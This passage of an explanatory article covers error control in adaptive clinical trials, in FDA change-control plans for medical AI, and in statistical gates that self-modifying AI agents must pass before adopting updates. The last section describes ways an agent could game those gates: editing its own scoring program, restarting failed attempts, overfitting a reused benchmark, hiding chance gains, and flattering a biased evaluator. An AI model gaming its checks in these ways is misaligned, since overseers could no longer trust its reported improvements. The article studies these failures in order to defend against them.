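The argument holds however the trial reaches its decision, including when it uses Bayesian rules, drops treatments, or changes how many patients get each treatment. One can imagine the computer generating every patient's outcome in advance, up to the trial's maximum size, and the program then reading only the outcomes it needs. Even a programming error doesn't invalidate the bound if the real trial runs the same faulty code. Yang and colleagues suggest that sponsors might eventually use the bound to calibrate trials in which a neural network decides when to stop.

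For the standard models analysed, the bound within a tile is highest at one of its corners, so the computer has to check only the corners. A tile also can't cross the line between a useless drug and a useful one, because the familywise error rate can jump there. Declaring a drug effective stops being an error as soon as the drug is even slightly better than the control.

### Validation and calibration

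The worked example assumed that the error rate at −0.25 was known exactly, but a sponsor would have only an estimate. Yang and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this.

Validation checks a design whose thresholds are already fixed. Suppose 136 of 10,000 simulated trials at −0.25 end in a false positive. An exact 95% upper confidence limit for the rate there is about 1.57%, and the Tilt-Bound extends this to a limit of 3.1% at zero. That is 0.6 percentage points above the true rate at zero. About two-thirds of the excess comes from the limited number of runs, which more runs would reduce, and the rest comes from the distance between −0.25 and zero, which smaller tiles would reduce. At any given point, there is up to a 5% chance that a limit calculated this way falls below the true error rate.

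Calibration chooses a threshold that meets the limit. The computer works backwards from 2.5% at the edge of the tile to find the error rate allowed at the simulated point, which is 1.23% in this example. It then simulates 9,999 trials at that point, sorts the results from most to least extreme, and uses the 122nd as the threshold. It repeats this for every tile and keeps the strictest threshold.

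The error rate is then at most 2.5% at every point in the region, averaged over the thresholds that the random simulations might have produced, so a particular threshold could be slightly too loose. The ordinary error limit for a trial is also an average.

Calibration has an advantage for a regulator because poor simulations weaken the sponsor's trial but don't break the error limit. If the sponsor uses too few runs or tiles that are too large, the threshold becomes stricter and the trial loses power. In the example, the threshold would be about 2.00 instead of 1.96, and the true error rate at zero would be about 2.3%.

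### A trial with four unknown response rates

Yang and colleagues tested calibration on a design that an FDA official had suggested. The design compares three treatments with a control, and combines a phase II trial to pick a treatment with a phase III trial to confirm that it works. Each patient either responds or doesn't, so the unknown parameters are the four response rates.

The first 200 patients are split equally among the four groups. The results are analysed after 200, 300 and 400 patients. At each analysis, the trial drops any treatment with less than a 15% probability of being the best. If one treatment looks more than 70% likely to succeed in phase III (60% at 400 patients), it is then compared with the control in up to 400 more patients. That comparison has one interim analysis, at which the trial can stop for success or futility. All the probabilities come from a Bayesian model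 that shares information among the four groups, as in the basket trial.

The calibration covered every combination of response rates between about 27% and 73%. It used 38.6 million tiles, which were small where the error rate was high and larger elsewhere, and ran between 2,048 and 524,288 simulated trials for each. The 960 billion simulations took five days on one graphics processor. Under the resulting rule, the trial succeeds at the final analysis if the posterior probability that the treatment beats the control exceeds 93.7%.

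The error rate is guaranteed not to exceed 2.5%, and at the worst point it is probably about 2.3%. Most of the difference, 0.16 percentage points, allows for uncertainty in the simulations. The Tilt-Bound, which covers the gaps between the points, accounts for only 0.06, so it reduced this design's power very little.

The error was highest when the control and two of the treatments had a response rate of about 62% and the third treatment had 27%, the lowest rate in the region. A statistician would normally look first at a different case, with all four groups equal. When one treatment does so badly, the model shares less information among the groups because their results differ so much. It then pulls the estimates for the other two treatments less towards the average, so a lead that arose by chance is more likely to remain. In the basket trial, the danger came from a very good group instead.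 A sponsor who had thought of these cases could have simulated them, but would still have needed to search for the response rate at which the error peaks.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee covers only the region that the sponsor simulated. When Yang and colleagues let the worst treatment's response rate fall below 27% without changing the threshold, the error rate rose above 2.5% and levelled off at about 3.1%. Simulating a wider region would have covered those cases but taken more computing. Another solution is to use the trial's own data to narrow the region. A sponsor could calculate a range that contains the true parameters with 99.9% probability and hold the error rate to 2.4% across that range, which would keep the total error rate to at most 2.5%.

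The guarantee also depends on the data model. The model for the four-group trial gives every patient in a group the same chance of responding throughout the trial. If care improves while allocation shifts, the trial can therefore still produce extra false positives, and running more simulations from the same model won't reveal them. The sponsor can repeat the simulations with other models, including ones in which response rates drift, but it has to think of those models first, and each adds parameters.

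Each extra unknown parameter multiplies the computation needed. A grid with 20 values for each of four parameters has 160,000 points, and with eight parameters it has 25.6 billion. Yang and colleagues show that four unknown parameters are manageable. Complicated rules add much less computation, because they slow each simulated trial but barely change the number of trials needed. So the method suits trials with elaborate rules if the outcomes depend on only a few unknown parameters, and is much less suited to trials with dozens.

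If the organisers make a change that the program doesn't include, the original proof no longer covers the trial. Yang and colleagues propose recalibrating at each interim analysis, using the remaining conditional error, much as Müller and Schäfer did for simpler designs. But each recalibration would add its own simulation error, and they leave the question of how these errors accumulate to future work.

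## Approving a series of updates to medical AI

A trial's error budget covers a decision about one drug, which stays the same afterwards, but software that reads medical scans can change every month. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a maker that wants to change it significantly has usually had to apply again. FDA now also accepts plans for future changes. These plans resemble a trial protocol in many ways, but they don't have to limit the errors that build up over a series of updates.

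### Changes agreed in advance

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices. The section lets FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for AI into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

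The description lists specific changes, such as retraining on new data or supporting another make of X-ray machine. The protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and their cumulative effect.

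One of the FDA's examples is a monitor for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) within a set margin of the original device's. If a retrained model meets both conditions, the maker can release it and keep a record. If the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker can't advertise that without a new application, because the plan didn't include it.

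FDA will also consider plans in which software installs the updates automatically, and suggests that makers set limits on how far such updates can go. A version FDA issued in August 2025 keeps the same three parts. Section 515C isn't limited to AI, but FDA's guidance for devices in general was still a draft in May 2026.

Few makers use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *April 2026*, a monthly count by the consultancy Innolitics (2026), lists three plans among 27 devices. Makers may face more pressure to adopt them. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, FDA reaffirmed PCCPs as its preferred approach when it refused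 to exempt computer-aided detection software from premarket review.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include the AI in many medical devices. These systems normally need a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), however, a change to a system that keeps learning in use does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later uses. The Act sets no numerical limit on errors over a series of updates. As adopted in 2024, it applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028, but it is unconfirmed whether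 the later date has become law.

### A protocol without an overall error limit

Most items in a trial protocol have a counterpart in a PCCP:

| Trial protocol | PCCP |
|---|---|
| Doses, populations and outcomes the trial may select | A limited list of specific modifications |
| Anticipated rule for adapting | Triggers for retraining, such as a set amount of new data |
| Criteria for enrolling patients | Criteria for collecting training and test data |
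| Main outcome | Performance measures, and the standard for a correct answer |
| Statistical test and threshold | Tests and acceptance criteria for each modification |
| Number and timing of interim analyses | Expected frequency of updates |
| Limit on false positives in the whole trial | None for the whole series of updates |
| Independent committee handles interim comparisons | Developers have no access to the test data, but the maker runs the tests |
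| Regulator reviews the results before approval | Maker files the results and releases the update |

A drug company must show FDA its results before it can sell a drug. But under a PCCP, FDA approves the procedure for updates, and patients can encounter a new version before anyone outside the company has checked its results. Feng, Emerson and Simon point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) that makers can gain from updates that improve nothing. A "new and improved" version may sell better, and competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

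The FDA asks the maker to specify the statistical tests it will use for each modification and to describe the modifications' combined impact. It does not ask the maker to limit the probability of releasing at least one bad update. That probability grows as the maker tests more versions, even if every test keeps to a 2.5% error rate.

Retesting can add to this. The maker may retest a failed version if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. If every failure led to one retest on new data, a bad version's chance of passing would nearly double. FDA does ask makers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it. A maker could also put an overall error limit in its protocol, but it doesn't have to.

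### Ten small losses

Feng and colleagues discuss several devices, including ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In its maker's evaluation, it caught 87% of the blockages. Suppose the maker released ten updates, and each was allowed a sensitivity two percentage points lower than the version before. Sensitivity could fall to 67%, and the software would then miss 33 of every 100 blockages instead of 13.

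This is bio-creep, a gradual decline through a series of replacements, each judged "not much worse" than the last. The term comes from drug development, where a company can test a new drug against an existing one that was accepted as not much worse than an older drug.

It is reasonable to allow a small loss because no finite test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, and because doctors may accept slightly lower sensitivity in return for many fewer false alarms. So makers often use a non-inferiority test, in which the null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least a set margin. The table shows such a test with a two-point margin, a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, and 90% power when the versions are equally good.

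| True sensitivity compared with the current version | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90% |
| 1 point worse | 37% |
| 2 points worse | 2.5% |
| 3 points worse | 0.02% |

If the versions disagree about 10% of patients with blockages, this test needs results from roughly 2,600 such patients.

Ten updates that each lose the full two points would almost never all pass at the first attempt. Smaller losses are more dangerous. If each month the maker submits a version one point worse than the current one, ten will pass in about 27 months on average, and sensitivity will fall from 87% to 77%. None of these approvals is a false positive, because each version was less than two points worse than the one before. A larger test set would speed up the decline by making it easier to show that each loss is within the margin.

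Comparing every version with the original prevents this, since a version with 77% sensitivity would almost never pass if the original had 87%. But a fixed reference can become too easy to match. If updates have raised sensitivity to 93%, a new version that lowers it back to 87% will still pass 90% of the time.

FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version. This prevents a sudden drop but still allows a slow one:

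| Comparison | Lowest sensitivity permitted after a rise from 87% to 93% |
|---|---|
| Current version only | No limit |
| Original only | 85% |
| Original and current version | 85%, in steps of up to two points |
| Every version approved so far | 91% |

Section 515C provides another fixed reference. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show they are equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a PCCP, the comparison must use the version FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. But once FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application, other makers can use it as their reference.

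### Approval as a stream of tests

Feng and colleagues treat the approval of updates as online hypothesis testing, in which hypotheses arrive one after another and the tester must decide on each without knowing what comes next. Their automatic change protocol is a fixed rule for making these decisions. At each time point, say once a month, the maker proposes a new version. The protocol tests the versions awaiting approval on newly collected patient data and selects which version doctors should use. A version that hasn't passed within a set time drops out.

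The maker may propose any update, including one designed after studying all the earlier results, so the method has to work even if the maker is trying to get bad updates approved. The maker only has to finalize each update before its test data arrive, much as with the second stage of a combination test.

The simulations measure each version's sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. A new version is acceptable compared with an older one if it is at most five percentage points worse on each measure and better on at least one. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. This definition counts bio-creep as an error, unlike an ordinary non-inferiority test against the current version.

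The Bad Approval Count is the average number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 time points. Feng and colleagues' first error-controlled policy, called the count policy here, keeps this number at or below a limit, which they set to 0.2 in their simulations. The probability of at least one bad approval in a window can't exceed the average number, so it is at most 20%, a much looser limit than the 2.5% for a drug trial. Over 200 time points, the 0.2 limit would allow an average of two or three bad approvals.

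With group-sequential tests, the policy can test a candidate several times as data arrive. If a candidate has a 1.3% error allowance and can be tested monthly for five months, a spending function divides the 1.3% among the five tests.

While one candidate is waiting, the protocol may approve another, and the waiting candidate must then be compared with that version too. Gate-keeping allows each comparison to use the full 1.3%. The protocol compares the candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. To be approved, the candidate has to pass every comparison. If it ought to fail any of them, it has at most a 1.3% chance of passing the first of those, so its chance of approval is also at most 1.3%.

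Alpha-investing sets the size of each candidate's allowance. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced this method in 2008 for long series of tests. The tester starts with an error budget, spends part of it on each test and can earn some back. Under the count policy, a candidate's allowance returns to the budget once its test has left the window. With a budget of 0.2 and one candidate per month, dividing the budget equally gives each candidate about 0.013. If the window never ended, no allowances would return, and the tests would lose power as the budget ran down.

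### Rewarding real improvements

The count policy gives a maker the same budget whether its updates are mostly good or mostly bad. Feng and colleagues' second policy, the ratio policy, gives a larger budget to a maker whose updates are clearly improving the device. Under this policy, an approved version becomes the new benchmark if tests show it is better than the previous one, this time with no margin for being worse.

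The policy controls two Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios. The first is the average number of bad approvals in a window, divided by one plus the average number of new benchmarks. The second replaces bad approvals with bad benchmarks, which are versions that became benchmarks without being better than the previous one. These ratios resemble the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejected null hypotheses that were true.

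To keep the first ratio at or below 0.2, the policy limits the allowances in each window to

total allowance ≤ 0.2 × (1 + number of new benchmarks).

A maker with no new benchmarks has a budget of 0.2, and a maker with two has 0.6. The tests for benchmarks have a separate budget that works the same way.

The denominator counts benchmarks rather than all approvals because each benchmark has to be better than the last. If all approvals counted, a maker could switch back and forth between two versions that are acceptable compared with each other, earning a larger budget each time without improving anything.

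Increasing the error budget after a success has a precedent in drug regulation, where every new trial starts with a fresh error rate. The ratio policy is similar but requires evidence of improvement first. It also allows more bad approvals when there are many good ones, so it suits a device whose users care about average improvement and can accept an occasional drop in performance.

### What happened in the simulations

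Feng and colleagues compared the two policies with simpler ones, running each simulation 50 times. In the first simulation, the maker tried to cause bio-creep. Each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The maker alternated which measure got worse, so any two updates in a row lowered both by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, candidates improved for 15 time points, then switched between declining and improving every ten time points.

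The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version, and the average number of bad approvals in the worst window.

| Policy | Steady decline: sensitivity | Bad approvals | Ups and downs: sensitivity | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.3 |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
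| Count policy | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| Ratio policy | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |

Comparing updates only with the current version lost seven points in the first simulation but gave the best result in the second. Comparing them only with the original worked well in the first simulation but badly in the second, where it approved 43 versions on average, including many that undid earlier gains. The count and ratio policies did well in both simulations. Specificity followed nearly the same pattern.

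Fifty simulation runs are far fewer than the 100,000 that FDA considers sufficient for most trial designs. Even with no bad approvals in 50 runs, the true share of runs with at least one could be as high as 6%. The main evidence for error control is a proof that adds up the candidates' error allowances. The simulations are more useful for showing the policies' drawbacks.

In one of these tests, the maker repeatedly retrained the same model on a growing data set. Sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole period under both error-controlled policies, and 84.0% when the protocol compared candidates only with the current version. Approving every update immediately gave 92.2%. Waiting for test data therefore lowered average sensitivity much more than the extra error control did. By the end, all the policies that allowed updates had reached about 95% sensitivity.

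In another simulation, each candidate was four points better than the version in use. This was harder for the cautious policies because every delay also postponed later improvements. Average sensitivity was 75.3% under the count policy, 75.7% under the ratio policy, 77.1% with comparison against the current version only, and 79.0% with immediate approval. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under the ratio policy and the current-version policy differed by 4%, but their table lists both at 80.2% sensitivity.

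These drawbacks are modest, but their size depends on the generous limit of 0.2 and a window of only 15 time points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic protocol handles the updates in between.

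The automatic protocol also never returns to an older version. If it approves a bad update, doctors keep using that version until a later candidate passes. FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria for returning to a previous version, and such criteria would be a sensible addition to the protocol.

### Patients, labels and delays

The proof assumes that patients and the source of their data stay the same over time. Feng (2020) considers this unlikely over long periods and develops a different approach for gradual changes in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. In a simulation where a candidate and the version in use alternately performed better, the final version under the count policy was 14 points less sensitive than the original.

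The protocol also requires the correct answer for each patient, which for some devices takes years to learn. The company GRAIL was developing a blood test for early cancer, and its study compared the test's results with doctors' diagnoses over the next 30 months. If candidates arrived monthly and dropped out after five months, each would be gone before any of its patients had complete results. If candidates could wait longer, about 30 newer ones would join the queue before the first had complete results. The maker could use the diagnoses that arrive early, but this might favour versions that are good at finding fast-growing cancers.

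Missing answers can be worse than late ones if the software influences which patients get a diagnosis. Suppose the current version flags 80 of every 100 cancers, and only flagged patients have a biopsy. A new version would flag 90, including 75 of those 80 and 15 that the current version misses. Biopsies confirm only the 80 cancers that the current version flagged, so it appears to have caught all of them and the new version only 75, or 94%. The new version fails a test that allows a drop of at most five percentage points, although it finds ten more cancers.

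The bias can also hide a decline in performance. If the maker judges each version only on the patients that version flagged, every version will appear to catch every cancer, however many it misses. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help. FDA asks makers how they will handle missing or unclear results, but leaves the method to them.

Doctors' reactions can also distort the records. When an alarm in intensive care prompts treatment that keeps the patient stable, the records may show a false alarm. A maker can avoid some of these errors by running a candidate update in the background without showing doctors its results, and by giving a random sample of patients the full diagnostic test whatever the software finds. Such testing is easy enough when it means a second reading of a scan, but hard to justify when it means a biopsy for people who appear healthy.

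## Error budgets for AI agents that modify themselves

A coding agent can find out within minutes whether its program works, while it can take years to learn whether a blood test for cancer was right. The agent can also propose changes to its own instructions, tools or training far more often than a company updates a medical device, so there are many more chances for a useless change to pass a test by luck. The Statistical Gödel Machine, mentioned earlier for its lifetime guarantee, sets a single error budget for all these chances combined.

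### Replacing a proof with a test

The name comes from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than continuing as it is. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a neural network, whose performance people measure by trying it out. Wu and colleagues ask instead for statistical evidence that a new version scores higher than the current one on a stated set of tasks. An update goes through five steps:

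1. The agent proposes changes and can screen them on development data as often as it likes.
2. The system freezes one candidate, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It opens a numbered attempt and reserves a share of the error budget for it before revealing any test data.
4. It runs both versions on the same fresh tasks and compares them task by task. If the test passes, the candidate replaces the current version. Otherwise the current version stays.
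5. It records the result and the share spent, even if the attempt failed or crashed.

Each attempt's share of the error budget has to be deducted before the data arrive, and it must stay deducted if the attempt crashes. Otherwise, someone could cheat by interrupting every attempt that was going badly and trying again with the same budget. Restarting the program must not reset the attempt number either, because early attempts get the largest shares.

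The scoring program and the spending record are in the protected layer described earlier, because an agent that could edit them could pass any test without improving, and no calculation of error rates would reveal this. This restriction makes the agent much less free to modify itself than Schmidhuber's original program was.

### Adding up the shares

The shares α₁, α₂, α₃, … of the error budget δ must add up to no more than δ. A false adoption occurs when the agent adopts a version that is no better than the one it replaces. Under the theorem, the probability that the agent ever makes a false adoption is at most δ, however many candidates it proposes.

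The proof is short. At attempt k, the candidate either improves on the current version or doesn't. If it does, adopting it is not an error. If it doesn't, the test passes it with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened at earlier attempts. Either way, attempt k produces a false adoption with probability at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

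P(any false adoption) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

This last step holds even when the attempts are dependent, as they are here because the agent builds each candidate on the results of earlier ones. Each test must still be valid given that history, and the simplest way to ensure this is to use fresh test data.

If the tasks and the scoring rule also stay the same, with probability at least 1 − δ every adoption raises the agent's true average score, and the score never falls. But there may be no adoptions, and a different series of changes might have led to a better agent.

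An agent with no planned end needs infinitely many shares with a finite sum. One schedule is

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when the shares are added, and the amount left after k attempts is δ/(k + 1). The table gives the figures for a 5% budget. Its last column shows the amount that an e-process starting with $1 must reach at each attempt.

| Attempt | Share | Total spent | Money needed |
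|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | $40 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | $120 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | $240 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | $2,200 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 4.88% | $32,800 |

The budget never runs out, but half of it goes to the first attempt. Developers who know they will make at most 40 attempts could instead give each one an equal 0.125%, which is a larger share from the sixth attempt onwards.

### What the gate prevented

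Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a problem small enough that they knew the true effect of every update. A program estimated 36 integrals (areas under curves) by dividing each into intervals, and its score was the share of answers within 0.001 of the correct value. Each update changed the number of intervals. They did 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of proposed updates.

| Policy | Runs with a false adoption | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
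|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if better on eight screening tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then test with a lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Without the gate, most runs adopted at least one update that lowered the score. The gate needed about nine times as many evaluations and ended about two points higher. But testing every candidate at the ordinary 5% level did just as well with slightly less work, so the benefit came from testing on more data, not from the lifetime budget. When the required accuracy was tightened to 0.0001, even screening alone made no false adoptions and reached the same final score as the gate with a third of the evaluations.

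The lifetime budget noticeably reduced false adoptions in a second set of simulations, which mixed useful, useless and harmful updates and gave noisier evidence about each. With the budget, 0.15 to 0.20% of runs had a false adoption, compared with 3.4 to 4.0% when each test used the 5% level. Nearly all of the difference came from updates with exactly zero effect. Even testing at 5% let through a harmful update in at most one run out of 2,000.

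The lifetime budget kept out those useless updates, but it also kept out some useful ones. When the best updates gained 0.25 on the simulation's scale, runs with the budget adopted 5.0 useful updates on average, against 5.4 with ordinary tests. When the best gained only 0.10, runs with the budget adopted 0.3, against 1.3, and their total improvement was about three-quarters lower. In these simulations the stricter guarantee was not worth the lost improvement, unless a useless update has some drawback that the score leaves out.

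The one certified run with real training included two attempts to replace the current version. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then trained three further versions from it with different settings and picked the best on development data. On 25,000 test draws, the new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate adopted the new version. A second candidate, trained from the first, scored 0.4 points higher on development data. But in testing, it was right and the current version wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the gate kept the current version. Testing took about a minute of computing in total for the two attempts, compared with four hours for training.

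The first version of the paper, from October 2025, presented more examples of this kind, but the September 2026 revision no longer counts several of them as certified. In experiments with small images (CIFAR-10) and a simulated spacecraft landing (LunarLander), the average gain was positive, but the lower confidence limits in the paper's graphs were below zero, so the results could not justify adoption. A run that adopted two of 40 proposed updates is now only an exploratory example. The first version reported an improvement of 5.5 percentage points on another image set, but a properly matched comparison gives 1.5. The corrections do not affect the theorem, but the evidence that the method works in real training now consists of one adoption and one rejection.

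### Later attempts need more evidence

Useful updates fail more often as their share of the error budget shrinks. A candidate with a true gain of 0.10 wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%. In the second set of simulations, the gate bets 20% of its money on each comparison and stops after at most 512. To accept this candidate at the 5% level, the gate must reach $20, which it has a 28.7% chance of doing. At the tenth attempt, the threshold is $2,200 and the chance is 4.6%. By the fortieth, the chance is 1.0%.

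The bet size is part of the problem. By the rule given earlier, the best bet on a 55-to-45 candidate is 10% of the money, and at 20% the money has no tendency to grow. But the tenth attempt would probably have failed even with a better bet, because the most powerful possible test on 512 comparisons would have only a 14.6% chance of detecting the improvement. Wu and colleagues also tried spreading the money over six bet sizes, which lowered the chance to 1.7%.

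More data would help, and the amount needed grows slowly. For a simple test with a fixed sample size, Wu and colleagues show that

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons are enough to detect a gain of μ with probability 1 − β. For a gain of 0.10 and 90% power, this comes to about 2,400 comparisons at the first attempt, 3,700 at the tenth, 5,000 at the hundredth and 6,300 at the thousandth. Halving the gain, on the other hand, makes the required number four times as large. If an agent's improvements get smaller as it gets better, the small gains will probably become unaffordable long before the shrinking budget does.

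Improvement must eventually stop if every attempt has the same limit on how strong its evidence can be. Suppose no set of test results is ever more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a useless one. A test that passes a useless candidate with probability αₖ then passes the actual one with probability at most C × αₖ. Summed over all attempts, these probabilities give an expected number of adoptions of at most C × δ, which is finite, so the adoptions eventually end.

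For 512 win-or-lose comparisons, however, C is 2⁵¹² and the limit on the expected number of adoptions has 153 digits, so it gives no practical idea of when an agent would stop improving. The argument also fails if the test sets keep growing, because C then grows too.

Starting a new 5% budget every year would restore the power of the tests but give up the lifetime guarantee. If no update ever helped, the agent used its full budget each year, and errors were independent between years, the chance of at least one false adoption in ten years would be about 40%.

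### Reusing one benchmark

Collecting fresh data for every attempt can be expensive, and most self-improving agents reuse the same benchmark. Both tests of the image classifier used images from one pool of 49,968. Wu and colleagues prove that new random draws from the pool are enough for a valid test, but only of accuracy on the images in that pool. Through repeated feedback, an agent could learn the pool's peculiarities and improve on those images without improving on any others.

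Suppose a program fills in 1,000 answer sheets at random for a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The benchmark's owner reveals only whether each sheet got more than half the answers right. The program reverses every answer on the sheets that didn't, then answers each question by a majority vote of all the sheets. It will get about 79% of the benchmark right but only 50% of any new questions. After the reversals, a typical sheet beats 50% by only about one percentage point, but the vote combines these chance advantages from all 1,000 sheets.

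Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this problem. A statistical test assumes that nobody used the test data to design the candidate, but the final set of answers comes almost entirely from that data.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. A program keeps the test set hidden and compares each score on it with the score on the training data. If the two are close, the program reports only the training score. If they differ, it reports the test score with random noise added. The analyst learns little about individual test examples, so the test set can be reused many more times. Reusing benchmarks has often caused less overfitting than the worst case, but an agent that searches automatically over hundreds of rounds may come closer to the worst case than human researchers have.

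### Counting the possible histories

The reusable holdout protects the accuracy of scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the decision to adopt an update. Its method, REUSE, compares candidates with the current version on one fixed test set and tells the proposer only which candidate, if any, it adopted. Hiding the scores can't be enough, because the answer-sheet program needed only one yes or no per sheet. REUSE must also account for the information that its decisions reveal.

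It does this by counting possible histories. If everything about the proposer is held fixed, including its development data and random choices, except what it learns from the test set, then its next candidate depends only on the earlier decisions. With one candidate per round, two rounds can go four ways, and each determines the current version and the third candidate. In principle, somebody could write out the whole tree of possibilities before drawing the test set. None of the candidates in the tree would depend on the test data, so each comparison would be an ordinary valid test. REUSE sets levels that add up to at most 5% over the entire tree, which includes every comparison that actually takes place.

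With K candidates per round, the level for each comparison in round t, after p adoptions, is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H × K],

where H is the number of possible histories with p adoptions. H equals Kᵖ times the number of ways to choose p of the t − 1 earlier rounds. For the tenth round after two adoptions, with one candidate per round, H is 36 and the level is about one in a million. REUSE spends half of that on the decision and half on a lower limit for the size of the gain.

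Testing at such a tiny level reduces sensitivity less than one might expect. Suppose the two versions get different results on 10% of tasks. With a test set of 2,000 tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect in that tenth round is about 3.8 percentage points. The same formula gives 2.8 points for the Statistical Gödel Machine, using its tenth share of the error budget and 2,000 fresh tasks, but its ten attempts would have used 20,000 tasks in total.

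Some such drawback is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of tests, a proposer can force a false adoption if the evidence required rises too slowly with the number of past adoptions. Their proposer works much like the answer-sheet program. It collects changes that happen to suit the test set, hides each one inside a small real improvement, and then proposes all the chance gains together.

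### Two hundred rounds on the same test set

Sun and colleagues had a small language model adjust a program that predicts forest cover from features such as elevation and soil type. The model could propose up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers measured true improvement on 50,000 examples that no method used. The table gives totals over 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples, and the average final gain in accuracy.

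| Method | Adoptions | False adoptions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the candidate with the largest gain | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| The same, editing one of the four best versions so far | 429 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Test each candidate at 5% ÷ 1,600 | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

In the second row, 20.7% of adoptions were false, the highest share for any method. REUSE made no false adoptions and finished about as well as the best method. With 10,000 test examples, it again made none, and the crude division by 1,600 nearly caught up, gaining 6.90 points against 7.19.

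REUSE had an advantage that the table doesn't show. Its proposer first tried candidates on 20,000 development examples and used the test set only when one looked clearly better. In ten further runs with the same settings, it used the test set about four times per run, so REUSE had few histories to correct for. At a third query after two adoptions, its test level would be 0.00017, more than five times the crude method's 0.00003. When Sun and colleagues made a variant use the test set in every round, it still had no false adoptions in 30 runs, but it made only 30 adoptions instead of 97.

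The final test, as well as the screening, prevented false adoptions. Another experiment cut the development set to 500 examples and let weaker candidates through the screening. REUSE then rejected all nine candidates that were not improvements and adopted 47 that were. Without the final test, five of ten runs had at least one false adoption.

Because there were only 30 runs, the proof is again the main evidence for the 5% limit. The proof also guarantees a minimum total improvement, but this minimum is very cautious, averaging 0.7 points in the ten further runs, where the real gain was 6.4 points.

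As with the integrals, the errors did little lasting damage. The method in the first row made 75 false adoptions but ended with the same accuracy as REUSE, because the worst of them lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and later updates made up for the loss. The case for a strict gate is stronger where one bad update can do harm before the next update.

### When the evaluator is biased

Both methods assume that the score measures what the developers care about. For open-ended work, the evaluator is often another language model. An update can raise the score without tampering with the protected layer if it changes the style of the agent's answers to one that the evaluator happens to rate more highly.

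Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a correction. For each candidate, the developers draw a second sample of tasks and score it both with the usual evaluator and with a more trustworthy reference, such as human judges who don't know which version they are judging. The difference shows how much the evaluator flatters the candidate. The gate then uses

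lower limit on the true gain = lower limit on the measured gain − upper limit on the bias.

Half of the error budget covers mistakes in the first limit and half covers mistakes in the second.

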